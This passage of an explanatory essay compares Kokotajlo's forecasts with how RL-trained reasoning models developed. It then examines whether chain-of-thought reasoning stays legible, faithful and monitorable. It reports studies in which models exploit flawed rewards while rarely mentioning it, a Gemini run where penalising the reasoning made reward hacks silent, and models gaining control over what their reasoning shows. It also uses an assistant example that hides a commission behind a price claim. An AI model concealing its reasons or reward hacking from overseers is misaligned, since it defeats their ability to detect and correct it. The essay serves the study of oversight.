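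Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek say that the base model's training text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and that some web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. To rule out copied reasoning, they applied RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model released the month before o1. After RL it scored 22.3% on the AIME, against 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. This shows that RL doesn't need examples from an earlier reasoning model, but a model built for mathematics already had a lot of ability for RL to bring out.

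Zhang, Neubig and Xiang Yue (2025) tested the question in a more controlled setting in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems that needed 2 to 10 operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. They counted a solution only if every step was right. On problems of the same length, RL improved the first attempt but not the score over 128 attempts, as Yang Yue and colleagues had found in the earlier study. When they applied RL to problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally, the score over 128 attempts rose by up to 42%, and the models also improved on problems with 15 to 20 operations.

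Zhang and colleagues conclude that RL adds ability at a model's "edge of competence", where problems are hard but not out of reach. This is expected from the GRPO formula, since a model learns nothing from a group of 16 failures. They also found that rewarding correct steps reduced reward hacking. This doesn't contradict DeepSeek, because the right steps in artificial problems are known in advance. Their models had only 100 million parameters, so the work is better evidence of how the two views can fit together than of what happened in o1 or R1. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that RL can take a model beyond its base's abilities, using a curriculum, or planned sequence of problems.

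If RL mostly draws out abilities a model already has, the streams of notes in Kokotajlo's forecast for 2024 failed because developers lacked a good training method, although the models were nearly ready. If RL adds abilities, the breakthrough he forecast for 2025 is closer to the truth, because in that forecast RL gives a pre-trained model a skill it lacked. In either case, RL fixed the unreliability he described, in which models could succeed once in many attempts but not reliably on the first.

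### Trained bureaucracies in 2026

Bureaucracies shaped by RL did appear, but later than single reasoning models. One of the closest matches is Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026. It creates subagents (model instances that work in parallel), assigns them parts of a task and combines their results. According to *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce*, Moonshot trained it by RL, with rewards for creating subagents and for solving the problem correctly.

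This is less than Kokotajlo described, because RL changes only the orchestrator, the agent that assigns the work. The Prompt Engineering Guide, an online handbook, explains that the subagents are fixed copies from an earlier stage of training. The orchestrator treats their results as outside information, as it would a web page. Training all the agents together would make it hard to assign credit, since a correct final answer doesn't mean every subagent did well, and the noisy rewards could make training unstable. These difficulties may help explain why the single model came first. R1-Zero also had only one score to learn from, but one network had written the whole text.

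K2.5 also differs from the forecast in who designs the structure. In the forecast, experts invent the bureaucracies, while Moonshot's orchestrator learns for itself when to split up a task. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, a product page for the later K2.6, advertises up to 300 subagents in an organisation "designed by AI itself". This is the company's own description, and people still chose the basic arrangement of one orchestrator with many subagents.

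## Whether people can read and trust the reasoning

Kokotajlo's "notes to self" and o1's chain of thought are both text, so people can read them, and a developer might notice a bad plan before the model carries it out. How well that works depends on three properties that are easy to confuse. Legibility is whether a person can follow the written reasoning. Faithfulness is whether the reasoning is an accurate account of what led the model to its answer. Monitorability is whether an overseer can tell from the reasoning how the model is behaving.

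Suppose an assistant has to buy a USB stick and picks Shop A because the shop pays the assistant's developer a commission. The table shows three notes the assistant might write.

| What the assistant writes | Legible? | Faithful? | Monitorable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Shop A is cheapest" | Yes | No | No |
| A note half in English and half in Chinese, giving the commission as the reason | Only to someone who reads both | Yes | Yes, if the overseer reads both |
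| "Shop A pays a commission, but the price decided it" | Yes | No | Yes |

The note about the price misstates the reason, but it alerts the overseer to the commission, so monitoring can work without a perfectly honest account. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) likewise leaves faithfulness to other tests. It scores legibility and "coverage", meaning whether the text contains all the reasoning the answer needed.

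### What the post expected researchers to do

In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo draws no conclusion about safety from the AIs' notes to self. In his forecast for 2024, the AIs' failures are dumb mistakes or openly wrong goals, not clever deception, so people notice and correct them.

In Kokotajlo's forecast for 2025, alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, ask models whether they are aligned and whether bigger versions of them would kill people. They also set up scenarios in which a model could seemingly gain from betraying people. Some AIs press a "kill all humans" button in one scenario, others refuse in another, and people can find evidence for almost any conclusion. In the game Diplomacy, researchers can at least compare a model's answer to "will you betray me?" with its next move, and the models often lie. At the end of his forecast for 2026, nobody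 can show what chatbots really believe.

Nobody in Kokotajlo's story thinks of reading the notes for this purpose. But the notes a model writes while working are a different kind of evidence from its answers to questions about itself, because the model needs the notes to do the task.

### The argument for reading the reasoning

The safety case for written reasoning rests on four premises:

1. Hard tasks require written reasoning.
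2. The reasoning is in ordinary language.
3. It reflects the model's real reasons.
4. Further training leaves this intact.

If all four hold, a model can't carry out a complicated harmful plan without writing it where an overseer can read it, but someone must still notice it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes monitoring as a chain of five conditions, including that the monitor catches the harm. It proposes tracking each condition with its own indicator and looking first at the earliest condition that fails.

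### Do hard tasks require written reasoning?

The main reason to expect so is that a model can work out only so much in one forward pass. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measured this limit by giving models questions to answer without any chain of thought and recording how long the questions usually take people. Frontier models such as GPT-5.5 correctly answered half of the questions that take people about three minutes. The time people need for questions that frontier models can answer at that rate has doubled roughly every year since 2019.

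At that rate, models would need more than seven years to progress from three-minute tasks to eight-hour ones. Ward and colleagues also point out that the length of tasks models can complete overall has been doubling every few months. The longest tasks therefore depend on written reasoning more than ever. But many harmful decisions would take a person no more than three minutes of thought.

The limit also moves as models improve. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low, Che and colleagues (2026) studied how training at OpenAI affects what models can do without writing, and found that reasoning without a chain of thought improves as a base model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity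 is the goal of pre-training, so a company can't easily avoid this effect without accepting a worse model. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link and urges all leading companies to publish their figures.

Some changes of architecture have the same effect, according to Wang and colleagues. This is why the reports about OpenAI's Astra caused alarm. draganover says Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before it writes a token. More loops allow more hidden steps of work per token. OpenAI's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports lower monitorability than for earlier models. Its tests measure how much incriminating information the chain of thought contains when the model misbehaves. A better base model could also have contributed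 to the drop, so the drop doesn't by itself show that looping lowered monitorability.

An overseer may not be able to tell from the amount of text that a model's monitorability has changed. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compares looped models called Ouro at four and eight loops on eight tasks. On most tasks, the models wrote about the same amount at both settings, and changes in length did not correlate significantly with changes in monitorability.

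### Is the reasoning in ordinary language?

R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. DeepSeek rewarded the model only for correct answers and format, so using a Chinese word in an English sentence didn't lower its reward. GRPO also penalized the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself, but DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest model every 400 steps. The penalty therefore slowed the drift but did little to keep the model's language close to the human text it had started from.

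For R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the chain of thought

For an English question, the language consistency reward is 0.95 if 950 of 1,000 words of reasoning are in English. DeepSeek added this number directly to the rest of the reward. To test its effect, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Language consistency decayed during training without the reward and held steady with it. The reward left mathematics scores about the same but lowered coding scores slightly. *DeepSeek-R1* describes this as a "slight degradation" and justifies the reward on the grounds that people prefer text they can read.

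In this case, making the reasoning more readable reduced performance slightly. The reward is also a crude measure, since a chain of thought can consist entirely of English words and still make no sense. Language mixing is a mild problem for oversight, because a bilingual reader can follow it. But *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and other organisations, warns that the same process could make reasoning hard to read, because models may drift further from the human text they first learned from as companies do more RL.

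Anyone can read R1's full reasoning, and outsiders can run the model to test it, but OpenAI showed o1's users only a summary. OpenAI said in its announcement that its reasons included user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought. It argued that monitoring works only if the model can express its thoughts unaltered, and that it therefore couldn't train the reasoning to follow company policies or please users. It also didn't want to show users unaligned reasoning directly.

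Monitoring is a serious reason to hide the raw reasoning. A company that displays it has an incentive to train it to be polite, which may make it less informative. But OpenAI could have given outside researchers access without showing the text to every user. Because it didn't, almost no one outside the company could check whether o1's reasoning was as useful for oversight as OpenAI hoped.

### Does it reflect the real reasons?

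Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested faithfulness in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. The hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, or an answer key in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged using the hint.

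Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using the hint 25% of the time on average, and R1 did so 39% of the time. For hints that involved something improper, such as information from unauthorised access, the figures fell to 20% and 29%. Claude's chains of thought averaged about 2,060 tokens when they left out the hint and 1,440 when they mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

The researchers then trained models in six RL environments with deliberate flaws in the scoring. The models learned to exploit the flaws on more than 99% of prompts. In five of the six environments, they mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

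These results are strong evidence that an overseer can't conclude a model is behaving well just because its written reasoning shows no sign of misbehavior. They are weaker evidence about complicated plans, because the hint experiments test faithfulness where a model has the least need to write out its reasoning. A model can follow a hint without writing anything about it, but it may have to write down a long calculation to complete it.

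A model that only occasionally mentions its shortcuts can still reveal a habit of taking them. If it takes the same kind of shortcut in ten tasks and has an independent 25% chance of mentioning it each time, the chance of at least one mention is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. The true figure could be much lower, because in practice the model may stay silent every time. Still, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

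### Does further training leave this intact?

Chen and colleagues also measured faithfulness while they trained a model by RL on final answers. Faithfulness rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set, so more RL didn't make the model's reasoning reliably faithful.

Training the reasoning text itself is riskier. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The details come from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During the run, features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while words about hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of hacks that the model left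 unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, became 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. The penalty thus made the reasoning look cleaner while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run where the training signal no longer depended on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often throughout, which suggests that the penalty was the cause. Google ran this experiment on a small scale and not as part of any production model.

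DeepSeek deliberately put similar pressure on R1. It scored helpfulness only on the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning, but it scored safety on the whole response, including the reasoning, to catch harmful content there. Some of R1's training therefore rewarded reasoning that looked safe. Nobody has shown that this made R1 less honest, but OpenAI said it had to avoid this practice with o1.

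Leaving the reasoning out of the reward may not be enough either. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* points out that the same weights usually produce both the reasoning and the answer. Training a model to give answers that people like can therefore change how it reasons in text.

The evidence conflicts on whether RL gives models more control over what their reasoning shows. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought when asked to, and considered this good news for monitoring. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell quickly with more post-training, which includes RL. Eight months later, Wang and colleagues found that RL and training on model-generated data can increase control. They say only that this can happen, so the effect may depend on the kind of training. According to Cheng, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more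 control than any model available in October 2026, but nobody knew this when the model came out because the test didn't yet exist.

Wang and colleagues measured monitorability only indirectly, through how well models reason without text and how well they control what the text shows. They call these measures imperfect proxies, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as companies scale up.

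### How the two mechanisms compare

In a bureaucracy of prompts, people can usually understand the messages between calls if nobody has trained the calls together. When a program sends a planner's output to a solver, for example, that output has to be text that an ordinary language model can process, and such a model learned from human text. The program can also log every message, though the messages may still leave out the real reasons for the plan.

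When a model is trained by RL on final answers, the same network writes the reasoning and reads it. Training changes how the network does both, so the reasoning only has to be useful to that network. The reward does not favour wording that people can follow.

Kokotajlo's bureaucracies lose their advantage in 2025, when developers fine-tune the whole system by RL. The parts can then adapt to one another as a single model adapts to its own notes, and having many parts means more private conventions to decipher. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 falls between the two arrangements. RL leaves its subagents unchanged, so the orchestrator has to give them instructions they can already follow, which probably keeps the instructions readable.

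### Kokotajlo's later views

By 2024 Kokotajlo was arguing that readable reasoning is valuable for safety, which his 2021 post had overlooked. In *Why Don't We Just... Shoggoth+Face+Paraphraser?*, published on LessWrong that November, he and Abram Demski suggested splitting a reasoning model in two. The "shoggoth", named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, writes the reasoning, and the "face" reads it and writes the answer. Only the face is trained on ratings of how good the answer looks, so training doesn't reward the shoggoth for making its reasoning look good. A paraphraser rewords the reasoning before the face reads it, so that its content can't depend on the exact wording.

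The result is a small bureaucracy that its designers structured to keep the text faithful to the model's reasoning. It addresses the problem of shared weights, but running extra models costs money, and rewording could lose details needed for the answer.

Kokotajlo, listed under the AI Futures Project, co-wrote the July 2025 paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and others. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the paper's co-authors asked developers to report on monitorability, and that a year later researchers were questioning how much of Astra's reasoning was visible. Pachocki also co-wrote the November 2026 study by Wang and colleagues.

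Kokotajlo doubted that companies would keep reasoning readable if that held them back. In *AI 2027*, which he co-wrote, the models of a fictional company called OpenBrain stop reasoning only in text in March 2027. They pass long lists of internal numbers, called "neuralese", from one step to the next, because a list can carry far more information than a token. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits, while a list of 4,000 16-bit numbers can hold 64,000 bits. People can't read such a list as they read a sentence.

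That forecast isn't due yet. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) covers only the first year of the scenario and estimates that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. If neuralese developed at the same rate, it would arrive about a year later than forecast, in early 2028.

Astra may point to an earlier date. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that the report about its architecture, if true, "may be the single worst development" for AI safety so far. But Astra still writes a chain of thought. Looping layers lets a model do more hidden computation before each token, which is a step towards neuralese but not the full replacement of text described in *AI 2027*. A small prediction market has given an 86% chance that a leading model will reason in neuralese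 before 2031. The market would probably also count reasoning in mixtures of text and images that people can't follow, so its criteria are easier to meet than those of Kokotajlo's forecast.

Others expect models to keep reasoning in text for longer. *My AI Predictions for 2027* forecasts that language models will still do so at the end of that year. It also predicts broad agreement that language models are plateauing, which would give companies less reason to change, but models have kept improving quickly in 2026. *AI 2027* itself gives a better technical argument. A model learning from existing text can train on many tokens at once, but neuralese feeds internal numbers from each step into the next, so training has to go step by step. Neuralese is therefore not worth the slower training until its gains are large enough.

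Training might also preserve readable reasoning or restore it. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. This stage uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. It improved monitorability in all three models they tested, whose reasoning had become less monitorable in different ways. A company would still have to accept any loss of performance that came with keeping the reasoning in text.
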